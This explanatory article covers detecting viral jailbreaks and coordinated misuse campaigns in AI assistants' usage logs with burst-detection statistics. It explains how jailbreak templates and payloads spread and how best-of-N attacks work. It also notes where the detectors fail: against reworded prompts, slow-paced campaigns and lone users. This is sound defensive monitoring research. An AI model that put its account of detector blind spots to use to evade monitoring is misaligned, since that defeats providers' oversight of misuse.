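# Burst detection in AI usage logs for spotting viral jailbreaks and coordinated misuse

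## What would a burst in an AI assistant's logs be a sign of?

Burst detection is a family of statistical methods for finding words or other countable items whose frequency in a stream of text suddenly rises. Researchers developed it on email, news and Twitter, where a jump in the use of a word often means that something has happened, such as an earthquake or a goal. *Event Detection from Social Media Stream* (Li, Chao and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the Twitter work, describes an event as a burst of activity "with certain features rising sharply in frequency as the event emerges."

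AI companies hold another stream of text, the conversations people have with assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some users try to get forbidden help from these assistants. If a trick for getting past the safeguards spreads on social media, hundreds of people may paste the same paragraph into the same assistant on the same afternoon. A burst detector might catch this, depending largely on what the company records and what the copies have in common.

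### What the logs hold

A usage log is the provider's private record of conversations with an assistant, including the time, the account and any safety flags. OpenAI calls them "abuse monitoring logs" in its developer documentation. These may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers (models that label text as, say, violent or sexual), and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the data the company collects alongside conversations: the name, contact details and payment information on the account; the IP address, browser, device and rough location; and the date and time of each request.

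Providers already search such records for repetition. Microsoft, for example, says its abuse monitoring for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service searches for "recurring content and/or behaviors" that suggest a breach of its rules. But a prompt that arrives fifty times every day is recurring without bursting, because a burst requires a rise in frequency.

Assistants also act as agents that run programs and use other software, so their logs can include actions as well as conversation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends recording each tool call, the documents the agent retrieved, the decisions of its safety policy and the cost, all with synchronised timestamps. A burst in such a log could be a surge of destructive operations or outgoing traffic, without any unusual wording.

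Outsiders cannot see the providers' logs. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the best-known public substitute, *WildChat*, by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share the transcripts. Their release covers April 2023 to May 2024 and holds 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, each with a time, a country and a scrambled form of the address. It has no account data, and some addresses changed in the middle of a conversation, so an address doesn't reliably identify a person. Its users are also not typical. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat leans heavily towards proficient "power" users and automated traffic.

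### Templates and payloads

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work for only a single request, while a universal jailbreak can be reused for many different harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests of leading models, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe, as opposed to a one-off in which the model happened to produce something toxic.

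A universal jailbreak prompt consists of a reusable template and a payload, the harmful request that the user inserts into the template. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) writes the whole prompt as x = e | p, an exploit e (its term for the template) joined to a payload p. On JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them in 2023, a typical entry ended in a placeholder that the user replaced with a request, leaving the rest unchanged.

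A detector could count e and p separately. If 500 people copy one template, the log gains 500 copies of e and perhaps 500 different values of p, so a count of the template's wording would jump while a count of harmful topics might barely move. People seem to share mainly the template. Piet and colleagues sorted 2,674 distinct prompts that earlier researchers had gathered from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and found 866 universal jailbreaks with no payload and only 72 with one. Even a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, separated template from payload with 95% accuracy.

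### Bursts, baselines and drift

Suppose a phrase appears in prompts to an AI assistant about 20 times an hour. The phrase is a feature, which is anything that can be counted over time, such as a text fingerprint, a topic or a safety flag. The time slice is one hour, and the baseline, the count expected if nothing unusual is happening, is 20. When users act independently of each other, chance alone typically moves the count by four or five in either direction (the square root of 20 is about 4.5), so an hour with 17 or 24 is not unusual. If the counts for the next four hours are 21, 95, 140 and 60, the last three form a burst, a period in which a feature's count is far above its baseline.

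An anomaly is any departure from what one expects, so the term is broader than "burst". For example, it is an anomaly if the phrase disappears for an hour, or if a single account sends requests day and night for a week, but neither is a burst of the phrase.

A template can also have a large total count without arriving in a burst. The second most common template in WildChat-4.8M, which asks the model to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, occurs 145,547 times. But Hicke and Tomlinson found that it is the only one of the ten most common templates that did not arrive in intense spikes late in the collection period.

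Drift is gradual change in the prompts a detector receives, which makes the detector less accurate if it isn't updated. If the phrase rises from 20 an hour to 40 over six months, a detector that still expects 20 and sounds an alarm at 35 will go off in most hours. One that recalculates its baseline every week won't sound an alarm, so it will miss the doubling. Piet and colleagues measured drift for a related tool, a classifier that judges prompts one at a time. They trained it on a month of data and ran it without retraining it for the next nine months, during which the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Their data was partly synthetic, since they drew many of the jailbreaks according to votes on JailbreakChat and attached payloads themselves, so the size of the effect could well differ on a live service.

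### Three things a provider may want to find

A viral jailbreak is one that many users copy independently, so its count rises almost by definition, though perhaps slowly. Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts in WildChat were exact copies of prompts circulating online, and they counted the seven most prominent. One known as "Do Anything Now" appeared 2,337 times from 531 users. Another appeared 3,903 times from only 211 users, so which of the two ranks higher depends on whether one counts prompts or users. These totals cover the whole collection, and the one for "Do Anything Now" averages about six uses a day. Those uses could have been concentrated in one week or spread over a year.

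A coordinated campaign is misuse that one person or group directs through several accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes real cases from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. The system in the paper uses a model to summarise each conversation, then clusters similar summaries. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on a single topic. The coordination broke the rules even though no single conversation did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexual role-play.

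Such a campaign might cause a burst if the operator switches on a hundred accounts at once. But the operator sets the pace and can instead spread the same work evenly over months. Tamkin and colleagues describe the clusters they caught as large, but do not describe them as fast-growing.

A burst detector is not useful for finding a lone user who wants help with one serious crime and tells nobody, because that person adds only one to whatever the provider counts. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, which needs a pattern across many conversations and so is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". If the lone user copies a viral jailbreak template, the prompt does fall within a burst, but among hundreds from people who are merely curious.

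Best-of-N jailbreaking is a partial exception. The attacker makes small changes to the same request and resends it, perhaps hundreds of times, until a version gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this technique as a reason for keeping prompts long enough to compare them. The attack produces a sharp rise in one account's activity, but the rise would be too small to notice in the total traffic of a service with millions of users, so only a detector with a baseline for each account would have much chance of catching it.

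A jailbreak's severity has little to do with how many people use it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic classed the jailbreak behind the order as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026). A narrow jailbreak offers other users little worth copying, so it may never cause a burst in the logs.

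### A tweet beside a log record

Most of what is known about bursts in short messages comes from Twitter, now X. X's *Data Dictionary* lists every field the company gives developers for a post, and the AI companies' policies give enough detail to compare a log record with a post.

| Field | Tweet | Log record |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The post, with separate fields for hashtags, links and mentions | The user's prompts and the model's replies, sometimes with classifier outputs |
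| Time | Time of creation | Date and time of each request |
| Author | A public account number and profile | A private account, plus IP address and device |
| Links between users | Replies, reposts, quotes and mentions | Very few |
| Who may read it | Anyone, if the post is public | A small number of authorised staff, and sometimes an employer |
| Length | 280 characters, with an extra field for longer posts | In WildChat, 296 tokens (words or pieces of words) per prompt on average |
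| Language | A tag for the language Twitter detected | In WildChat, 68 languages, with English in 53% of turns |

The row on links matters most. A repost links to the original, so an analyst can trace a phrase from one person to the next, but two log records with the same text have no such link. They could come from two strangers who read the same forum or from one person with two accounts, so matching text alone can't distinguish a viral jailbreak from a coordinated campaign. The logs do hold a few traces of contact. OpenAI mentions shared conversations, uploaded address books and "the people with whom you interact", but none of these would show that a user had copied a prompt from a website.

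AI logs usually give more text to work with than tweets, which Li and colleagues describe as short and often misspelt, abbreviated or in mixed languages. Two people could easily choose the same hashtag by chance but are very unlikely to write the same three hundred words, so a long identical prompt is good evidence of a common source. The logs also contain the model's reply, which can show whether a jailbreak worked.

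Access to AI logs is much narrower, and no outside researcher can collect a week of prompts the way many collected tweets. Anthropic says that, for business customers covered by its 2026 retention policy, none of its staff can read stored conversations by default, a small set of approved reviewers may open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof record is kept each time they do. Administrators of a workplace ChatGPT account can read what employees write. Courts can also order companies to disclose logs, as Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* reported.

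### Four assumptions

No one appears to have published a test of a burst detector on an AI provider's own logs. Piet and colleagues thought live traffic would be the most accurate test of their jailbreak detectors, but they ruled it out because of privacy restrictions. The claim that burst detection transfers from Twitter to usage logs therefore depends on four assumptions, all of which must hold.

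1. Copies share something countable. For users who paste a template unchanged this is plainly true. It is less clear for those who reword it, and Tamkin and colleagues note that several of the campaigns they found used formats that would have evaded simple string matching.

2. The number of copies rises quickly against a stable baseline. Ordinary use does shift. In Bing Copilot, Hicke and Tomlinson found, simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2% between April and September 2024, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individuals hardly changed their habits; the newcomers were different. Spread over six months these are slow movements, and a rise within hours should still stand out against them. A jailbreak that took months to spread might not.

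3. Analysts can see the rise under the privacy rules. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its abuse monitoring logs. For general research, Anthropic's clustering system discards any cluster below a minimum number of accounts and conversations, which would hide a new jailbreak in exactly the hours when few people have it. Anthropic lifts that limit for safety investigations and restricts who may see the results.

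4. Analysts can tell harmful rises from harmless ones. WildChat-4.8M gives reason to worry. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters, and 39% of the dataset qualified. The most common template, with 200,698 copies, sets up a playful chatbot for a gaming group. Templates for jobs such as translation caused huge spikes in daily conversations and in the number of distinct IP addresses as well, so counting people instead of prompts would not have screened them out. In the earlier release, according to *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024), over half of the 15,000 interactions labelled German begin with the same request for ten keywords. Keywords were also what one of the networks that Anthropic banned was asking for. The wording of such a request does not settle whether it belongs to a campaign, and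 a burst detector that counts words has nothing else to go on.

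## How do burst detectors find a sudden rise in a text stream?

All burst detectors compare a feature's count with its baseline. Some test each time slice separately, while others add up evidence over many slices. A detector that tests each hour separately can miss a jailbreak prompt that spreads slowly.

If an assistant handles 10 million conversations a day and a phrase occurs in one of every 100,000, the phrase appears in 100 conversations a day, or about 4.2 an hour. This example assumes for now that traffic is constant, though real traffic rises and falls through the day.

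### Testing one hour at a time

If users choose their words independently, each conversation is like the toss of a heavily weighted coin, with probability p of containing the phrase. The number of uses among N conversations then follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly x uses is

P(x) = C(N, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(N − x)

where C(N, x) is the number of ways to pick x conversations out of N. The expected count is Np. The standard deviation, which measures how far counts typically stray from that, is √(Np(1 − p)). Guille and Favre (2015), in *Event detection, tracking and visualization in Twitter*, use this model for word counts, although their own detector, MABED, counts only tweets that mention another user.

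For a rare phrase, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answers and needs only the expected count, λ:

P(x) = λ^x · e^(−λ) / x!

A Poisson distribution with mean λ has a standard deviation of √λ. For the imagined phrase, λ is 4.17 uses an hour and the standard deviation is 2.04. An alarm set three standard deviations above the baseline has a threshold of 10.3, so it goes off at 11 uses in an hour.

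The alarm would sound by chance in about one hour in 260, or once every eleven days. The bell curve puts the rate at about one hour in 740, which is too low because Poisson counts this small are lopsided, with more high values than the bell curve allows for. One false alarm every eleven days is tolerable when tracking one phrase, but that rate is too high when tracking a million.

The test works much better on rare features than on common ones. A word that occurs in 1% of conversations appears about 4,170 times an hour, with a standard deviation of 64, so only a rise of nearly 200 uses would trigger the alarm. If 50 people paste the same template in an hour, they will barely change that word's count, but they will raise the count of a phrase that normally appears four times an hour more than tenfold.

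The length of the time slice affects which bursts a detector catches. Suppose the imagined phrase gets 30 extra uses within two hours. The hourly counts jump far above 11, but the daily count only rises from 100 to 130, which is exactly three standard deviations. Four extra uses every hour would usually not trigger the hourly alarm but would nearly double the daily count.

Astronomers have the same difficulty with gamma-ray bursts, flashes from distant exploding stars that last from a fraction of a second to minutes, so their satellites count photons over several lengths of time at once. Ward, Dilillo and colleagues (2022) report in *Poisson-FOCuS* that of 953 events that triggered the Fermi satellite's burst monitor in its first four years, 135 triggered it on timescales that an earlier instrument had not checked.

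Real counts also vary more than the Poisson formula predicts, since users copy each other and one script can send the same prompt fifty times. Statisticians call this overdispersion. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) describes how disease-surveillance systems handle it by estimating a factor φ from past data and taking the variance to be φλ instead of λ. If φ were 3 for the imagined phrase, the alarm threshold would rise from 11 to 15.

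The test takes about as little computation as a detector can, with one count and one comparison per phrase per hour. But it checks each hour separately, so a phrase could appear ten times an hour for a month, well over twice its normal rate, without setting off the alarm.

### Kleinberg's two-state model

Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, wanted a better way to organise his own email. Messages about a grant proposal would arrive in flurries with pauses between them, and a simple rule about the gaps between messages tends to split one long flurry into many short ones. He therefore modelled the stream as switching between a low state and a high state, with a penalty for each switch.

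Kleinberg's original model uses the time gap x between messages. In the low state, x follows the exponential density α₀e^(−α₀x), which has an average of 1/α₀. The high state has a larger rate, α₁, so its gaps are shorter on average. Kleinberg also wrote a version for documents that arrive in batches, such as the papers at a yearly conference, and this version suits hourly counts from a usage log.

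The calculation starts with the base rate, p₀ = R/D, where D is the number of conversations in the whole series and R is the number that contain the phrase. The raised rate is p₁ = s·p₀, where s is chosen by the analyst. Setting s = 2 means looking for a doubling of the base rate.

Each hour then has two costs, one for each state. If r of the hour's d conversations contain the phrase, the cost of state i is

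σ(i) = −ln[C(d, r) · pᵢ^r · (1 − pᵢ)^(d − r)]

The expression in brackets is the binomial probability of the observed count, so a state's cost is higher when its rate makes that count less likely. The low state has the lower cost for an hour with four uses, and the high state has the lower cost for an hour with twenty.

If these were the only penalties, the model would switch state whenever a count crossed a fixed threshold, much like the hourly test. Kleinberg therefore adds a penalty of γ ln n for each move from low to high, where n is the number of time slices and γ is usually 1. Moving back down adds no penalty. The added penalty keeps a single mildly busy hour from starting a burst and can keep a burst going through a brief lull.

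What remains is to find the cheapest sequence of states. Checking every sequence would take too long, since even 12 hours allow 4,096 of them. Instead, the algorithm works forward one hour at a time and keeps two totals: the lowest cost of any sequence that ends this hour in the low state, and the lowest cost of any that ends it in the high state. With τ for the switching charge, the rule is

Cⱼ(t) = σⱼ(t) + the smaller, over both previous states i, of [Cᵢ(t − 1) + τ(i, j)]

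At the last hour, the algorithm takes the smaller total and traces the choices that led to it back to the start. Every stretch in the high state is a burst. Its weight is how much using the high state there, instead of the low one, reduces the total, and analysts can rank bursts by weight. According to *Discovering bursts revisited* (Tatti, 2019), the running time is proportional to the number of time slices multiplied by the number of states, so a week of hourly counts takes a few hundred small steps per phrase.

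To check that the bursts in his email weren't caused only by when messages arrived, Kleinberg shuffled the messages among the same arrival times and ran the model again. The total weight of the bursts fell from 369,980 to an average of 25,141.

He also tried it on the web browsing of about 80 students in two classes, which is closer to a usage log. He found the bursts of visits to each web address and counted the different people in each burst. Among bursts with at least ten people, many of the heaviest were visits to class readings, shortly before and during the sessions where they were discussed. A provider could count accounts in the same way to tell whether many people are pasting the same template or a single account is running a script.

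The results depend on s. When Kleinberg analysed two centuries of State of the Union addresses, small values often gave bursts lasting several decades, and he needed an s of 8 or 16 to pick out events lasting five to ten years. *Tracking Triadic Cardinality Distributions for Burst Detection in High-Speed Multigraph Streams* (2017) criticises models of this family for assuming that arrivals are independent and Poisson-like, with no spam or bots. That could be a serious problem for AI logs, given how much automated traffic Hicke and Tomlinson found in WildChat.

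### Cumulative sums

Factories have used the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method since the 1950s to detect when a production process goes outside its limits. Epidemiologists later adopted it. The review *Cluster Detection Mechanisms for Syndromic Surveillance Systems* found it was the most common method of its kind in syndromic surveillance, which looks for early signs of an outbreak in data such as symptoms recorded at hospitals.

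CUSUM keeps a running total, W, for each feature. Ward and colleagues give the version for Poisson counts. With s again standing for the size of the rise the analyst is looking for, each new count x changes the total to

W = max(0, previous W + x · ln s − λ(s − 1))

When the detector tests for a doubling in use of the imagined phrase, each hour adds 0.69x − 4.17 to the running total W, where x is the number of uses that hour. Six uses leave W almost unchanged, seven or more raise it, and fewer than six lower it. W can't fall below zero, so a quiet week doesn't build up a deficit that a later rise would have to cancel. The alarm sounds when W passes k²/2, where k is a number of standard deviations, so the threshold is 4.5 for k = 3.

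This hourly score is nearly the same as the one in Kleinberg's model, where the difference between the low-state and high-state costs for a rare phrase also comes to x ln s − λ(s − 1). Both methods add up these scores, but CUSUM compares the total with a threshold as each count arrives, while Kleinberg's model uses the whole series to mark where each burst began and ended.

CUSUM takes very little compute and memory to run, since it stores one number per phrase. Ward and colleagues prove that for any fixed window, such as "the last six hours", some CUSUM setting catches every burst the window would catch.

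Disease surveillance often uses a simpler form of CUSUM, which subtracts an offset from each day's excess over the average and adds up the results. The offset is hard to choose. If it is too small, the detector responds to every fluctuation. The usual theory sets it at half the expected jump. *Early detection of influenza outbreaks*, which tested the method on health data from Washington, DC, points out that this theory assumes a single jump to a new level, while real outbreaks grow. Analysts therefore have to tune the offset on past data.

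Ward and colleagues avoid the choice by checking every possible size of rise at once. To do this, their algorithm keeps a short list of times at which a burst might have begun and drops any that can no longer provide the best evidence. After a year of hourly counts, the list would have about five entries on average. In eight days of data from the Fermi satellite, the algorithm found all six gamma-ray bursts that the satellite's own software had caught, plus a likely one that the software had missed.

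The alarm threshold also needs tuning. Salmon and colleagues used a CUSUM to detect a doubling in weekly *Salmonella* cases in Germany, and found through simulation that a threshold of 4 kept the chance of a false alarm below 10% a year. An hourly log produces as many counts in just over two days as a weekly series does in a year, so it would need a higher threshold to keep false alarms as rare.

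### A spike and a slow climb

The table below compares two invented 12-hour periods for the imagined phrase. Each contains 80 uses, where the baseline predicts 50. The extra uses arrive within two hours in one period and build up gradually in the other. The score for each hour is 0.69x − 4.17, where x is the number of uses in that hour.

| Hour | Spike: count | Score | CUSUM | Climb: count | Score | CUSUM |
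|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1.4 | 0 | 4 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.7 | 0 | 5 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −2.1 | 0 | 3 | −2.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.7 | 0 | 5 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | −1.4 | 0 | 6 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 21 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 17 | 7.6 | 18.0 | 6 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 3 | −2.1 | 15.9 | 9 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 5 | −0.7 | 15.2 | 8 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
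| 11 | 4 | −1.4 | 13.8 | 10 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| 12 | 3 | −2.1 | 11.7 | 9 | 2.1 | 10.3 |

All three methods detect the spike. The hourly test raises an alarm at hours 6 and 7, and CUSUM passes 4.5 at hour 6. In Kleinberg's model, the penalty for entering the high state is ln 12, or about 2.5. Hours 6 and 7 together score 18.0, so the best path enters the high state for those two hours and then returns to the low state.

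The count never reaches 11 during the climb, so the hourly test misses it. CUSUM triggers an alarm at hour 10, when the count is only 8. Kleinberg's model marks hours 6 to 12 as a single burst with a weight of 10.3, despite a slight dip at hour 7.

Kleinberg's model can date the start of the climb to hour 6 only because it uses counts from later hours. An analyst who reran it every hour would first see a burst at hour 9, one hour before CUSUM detects it. The model is earlier only because its penalty for entering the burst state, 2.5, is lower than CUSUM's threshold of 4.5. That penalty grows with the length of the series. With a full week of hourly counts, it would be 5.1, and the burst would first appear at hour 10.

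CUSUM's drawback is that its alarm can keep sounding after a spike ends. Five hours after the phrase has returned to normal, the total is still 11.7. At the normal rate it falls by only about 1.3 an hour, so the alarm would continue for roughly six more hours unless someone reset it.

These results use a baseline from earlier, quieter weeks. Kleinberg's formula instead takes the base rate from the series under study, which here is 80 uses in 12 hours, or 6.7 an hour. The raised rate becomes 13.3, and an hour needs at least ten uses to count in favour of a burst. The detector still finds a burst in the spike, but it no longer finds one in the climb, where only hour 11 has a positive score, of less than 0.3.

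Tatti makes this criticism of the model in general. In one of his examples, a burst fills 300 of 500 gaps, and using Kleinberg's base rate recovers the burst much less accurately than using the true rate. Tatti instead tries many base rates and keeps the one that fits best, which takes longer but remains practical for long series. A provider with months of older logs could calculate the rate from those, provided the phrase was in use then.

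Data from real outbreaks provide some support for CUSUM's advantage on slow rises. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks* compared CUSUM with a set of simple short-baseline tests on Ross River virus disease in Western Australia. CUSUM detected significantly more of the outbreaks that epidemiologists considered important, but the simpler tests were faster among outbreaks detected within the first seven days. A provider worried about both slow and sudden rises in jailbreak use could run CUSUM alongside an hourly test, since both take little compute.

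### Daily and weekly cycles

The example so far has assumed constant traffic, but real traffic varies with the time of day. Suppose the imagined assistant is twice as busy as average on weekday afternoons. The phrase would then appear about 8.3 times an hour even when nothing unusual was happening, and an alarm fixed at 11 appearances an hour would go off in more than one busy hour in five. At night, with a quarter of the average traffic, the phrase would appear about once an hour, and a real tenfold jump would go unnoticed.

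Multiplying p by the number of conversations in each hour fixes much of this, moving the alarm level to 17 in the busy hours and 5 at night. But adjusting for total traffic won't remove cycles in what users do. A phrase from homework questions, for example, may take up a larger share of conversations on school nights.

Emergency department visits also follow a weekly pattern. *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system* (Muscatello, Churches and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that monitored emergency departments in Sydney during the 2003 Rugby World Cup. Its simple Poisson test gave false alarms caused only by the day of the week. Its modified CUSUM removed the weekly pattern by comparing each day with the same weekday one week earlier.

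With more history, analysts can fit the cycle as a curve. Salmon and colleagues give a model in which the expected count follows a trend plus a repeating wave:

ln λ(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂ cos(2πt/P) + β₃ sin(2πt/P)

P is the length of the cycle, which is 168 for a weekly pattern in hourly counts. Adding more waves can capture a more complicated shape. CUSUM then uses λ(t) for each hour instead of a fixed λ. In *A Simulation-Based Study on the Comparison of Statistical and Time Series Forecasting*, CUSUMs that allowed for a trend did better than other versions on data with trends and yearly seasons, but no method was best for every kind of data.

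A detector can also keep recalculating its baseline from recent counts. Salmon and colleagues describe a method called EARS C1, which takes the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven counts and raises an alarm if the new count is too many standard deviations above the mean. This method needs very little history, but in the slow climb the baseline rises along with the counts. By hour 12, the average of the previous seven hours is 7.7, and an alarm set at three standard deviations would require a count above 12.

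A burst can also hide the next one by raising the alarm threshold. Salmon and colleagues found that after a 2011 *Salmonella* outbreak, the threshold rose so high that the method would have missed a smaller outbreak. In the spike example, the threshold at hour 8 would be about 30, so a second wave as large as the first would not trigger an alarm. Leaving a gap between the baseline period and the present partly solves this. Ward and colleagues, for instance, left the most recent four seconds out of their baseline estimate. The gap has to be longer than the rise being detected, which is awkward for a jailbreak that spreads over weeks.

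### Phrases with no history

A newly written jailbreak template may contain phrases that nobody has typed to the assistant before. For these phrases, the expected count and standard deviation are both zero, so the formulas score a single use as infinitely surprising.

It is more sensible to assume that the phrase is very rare. If it is absent from the last 30 days, or 300 million conversations, its true rate is probably below one in 100 million, or 0.004 uses an hour (a standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of trials). Even with this baseline, a single use is more than three standard deviations above the expected count. People write new sentences all the time, so an alarm for each new phrase would be useless.

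In practice, the provider has to pick a minimum, such as 20 accounts within a day, and ignore anything smaller. That minimum depends on the number of reviewers and on how many harmless new phrases reach the same level, so the provider can't get it from a baseline. For example, after a popular new film or a homework assignment comes out, users of hundreds of accounts may send an assistant the same unfamiliar words.

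A new monitoring system can miss a rise that began before the system had a normal baseline. The Sydney system missed a rise in childhood diarrhoea and a state-wide outbreak of whooping cough for this reason. A jailbreak that was already popular when a provider started counting would also look normal.

### Ranking phrases and grouping words

Twitter researchers have also tried to rank the fastest-rising phrases and to combine words that belong to the same event. One ranking method is the trending score, which Benhardus and Kalita proposed in 2013 and Guille and Favre summarise. It takes a phrase's frequency relative to other phrases in the same time window, then compares the result with the phrase's values in other windows. In its simplest form, the score is the phrase's current share divided by its usual share.

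The score takes little compute and works well when total traffic changes. But a ratio doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A phrase that people use once every ten hours gets a score of ten each time somebody types it, and so does a phrase that goes from 100 uses an hour to 1,000. Without a minimum count, very rare phrases would fill the top of the list. A phrase with no past use would have no score, because its usual share is zero.

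If 200 people paste a 300-word template in the same hour, dozens of its phrases will burst at once. Grouping those phrases can give an analyst one alarm instead of dozens. TwitterMonitor, one of the systems that Li and colleagues survey, groups bursting words that appear together in many of the same tweets. Li and colleagues warn that such methods often pick up misleading correlations, and that comparing terms with each other can take too much computing to do live.

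EDCoW, which Weng and Lee (2011) introduced in *Event Detection in Twitter*, groups words whose use rises in a similar pattern. Every ten minutes it scores each word by its share of tweets, multiplied by a factor that is larger for words that have been rare so far. It then analyses the scores with wavelets, short waves that can show both when a change happened and how fast it was. If the latest hour makes a word's pattern more varied than it was the hour before, the word gets a strong signal for that hour. EDCoW discards words with weak signals, measures how closely each remaining pair rises together, and splits the resulting network into groups, each meant to represent an event.

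Comparing pairs of words takes the most computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of words. Weng and Lee started with 8,140 words, which would make 33 million pairs. Fewer than 5% of the words passed the filter, leaving at most about 80,000 pairs. A usage log with millions of distinct phrases would need a much stricter filter.

Weng and Lee tested EDCoW on 4.3 million tweets from users in Singapore in June 2010. At one filter setting, 16 of the 21 events it reported (76.2%) each matched a single real event. At the other four settings they tried, precision was between 0% and 22.5%. They had no complete list of that month's events, so the number it missed is unknown.

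They also removed words that appeared fewer than five times a day on average, because they considered rare words less likely to belong to an event. This filter would suit jailbreak detection poorly. A phrase that people pasted 100 times in one afternoon and never again would average just over three uses a day across the month, so the filter would delete it before the search began.

One of the 21 events mixed two unrelated stories that people discussed on the same day, an award for the actress Kristen Stewart and a basketball game with Kobe Bryant. EDCoW merged them because it compares only the timing of words. Two unrelated templates that became popular in the same hour could also be merged, unless the detector checked that the words occur in the same messages, as TwitterMonitor does.

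## What do public mentions add on Twitter, and what could replace them in private logs?

The detectors described so far count words without regard to who wrote them or for whom. On Twitter, a detector can also use mentions, which are links a user creates by typing another person's username after an @ sign. Replies and retweets contain a mention automatically. Guille and Favre designed MABED (mention-anomaly-based event detection) to count a tweet towards a word only if the tweet also contains at least one mention. They expected these counts to be a better guide to important events than word counts alone.

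Users normally have nobody to mention in a conversation with an AI assistant. The wave of image requests to Grok, the assistant built into X, was an exception because the requests were public mentions. Other providers would need a substitute for mentions in their private logs.

### How MABED works

MABED cuts a collection of tweets into equal time slices. Let M(t) be the number of tweets in the whole collection that contain the word t and a mention, and let N be the number of all tweets. If slice i holds N(i) tweets, the expected count is

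E(t, i) = N(i) · M(t) / N

so a busy evening raises the expectation along with the traffic. The anomaly is the gap between the actual count, M(t, i), and the expected one:

anomaly(t, i) = M(t, i) − E(t, i)

To score a burst that runs from slice a to slice b, MABED adds up the anomalies:

Mag(t, a, b) = anomaly(t, a) + … + anomaly(t, b)

MABED then finds the start and end that make this sum as large as possible. A month of half-hour slices contains about a million possible intervals, but the algorithm needs only one pass through the slices. It keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, and records the highest value so far and where that run began. CUSUM uses nearly the same running total, but MABED needs the whole series and has no alarm threshold.

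Suppose the 12-hour spike and slow climb from the earlier table were counts of tweets with mentions, and those 12 hours were the whole collection. Each series has 80 uses, so if traffic is constant, the expected count is 6.7 an hour. MABED's highest-scoring interval is hours 6 and 7 for the spike, with a score of 24.7, and hours 8 to 12 for the climb, with a score of 10.7. Kleinberg's model missed the climb when it took its base rate from the same 12 hours. MABED finds it, but only because any word whose count varies has some interval with a positive score, so the ranking has to separate real events from noise.

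That ranking uses raw tweet counts, which favours common words. A word that appears about 4,170 times an hour will exceed its average by more than 25 in roughly one hour out of three by chance alone, and so would outrank the spike. This mattered less for Guille and Favre, who removed trivial words in advance and were looking for the largest events on Twitter. A provider looking for a new jailbreak would do better to divide each anomaly by its standard deviation.

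An interval can include slices with negative anomalies if later slices more than make up for them, so an event isn't split when the count drops overnight. But MABED gives each word only one interval. If a jailbreak template came back a month after its first wave, MABED would report either the larger wave or one long interval covering both.

A single word rarely explains an event, so MABED adds others. It takes the ten words that appear most often in the same tweets as the main word during the interval, then checks whether their counts rise and fall together. If Δ is the change in a word's count from one slice to the next, the correlation between the main word t and a candidate q is

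ρ = Σ Δt·Δq / √(Σ Δt² · Σ Δq²)

and the candidate's weight is (ρ + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. In their tests, Guille and Favre kept words with a weight of at least 0.7. For the shooting at the Fort Hood army base in Texas in November 2009, the main words were "hood" and "fort", and the related words included "shooting" (0.83) and "army" (0.75). Because candidates must share tweets with the main word, MABED is less likely than EDCoW to join two stories that merely happened on the same day.

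MABED first detected "hood" and "fort" as separate events. It treats two events as duplicates if each event's main word appears in the other's description and their intervals overlap by more than a set fraction of the shorter one, which was half in the tests. It links all such pairs, merges each connected group into one event, and keeps the interval and score of the highest-ranked member. It works down the ranking until it has the requested number of distinct events.

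### What the mentions contributed

Guille and Favre tested MABED on two collections of tweets. The English one holds all 1,437,126 tweets that 52,494 US-based users posted in November 2009, and 54% of them contain a mention. The French one holds 2,086,136 tweets from March 2012 that name the main candidates for president, and 68% of them contain a mention. One of the methods they compared with MABED was a variant that differs only in counting every tweet that contains a given word, rather than just those that also contain a mention.

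Two graduate students separately judged the 40 top-ranked events from each method on each collection. They assessed whether each description made sense and referred to something traditional media might cover. An event counted as correct only if both students said yes.

| | English: correct of 40 | English: precision | French: correct of 40 | French: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MABED | 31 | 0.775 | 33 | 0.825 |
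| Variant without mentions | 25 | 0.625 | 29 | 0.725 |

Guille and Favre also report an average gain of 17.2% in the F-measure, which combines precision with recall. Recall here is the share of the 40 that were correct and not duplicates, rather than the usual share of all real events that a method finds, so it doesn't measure what either method missed.

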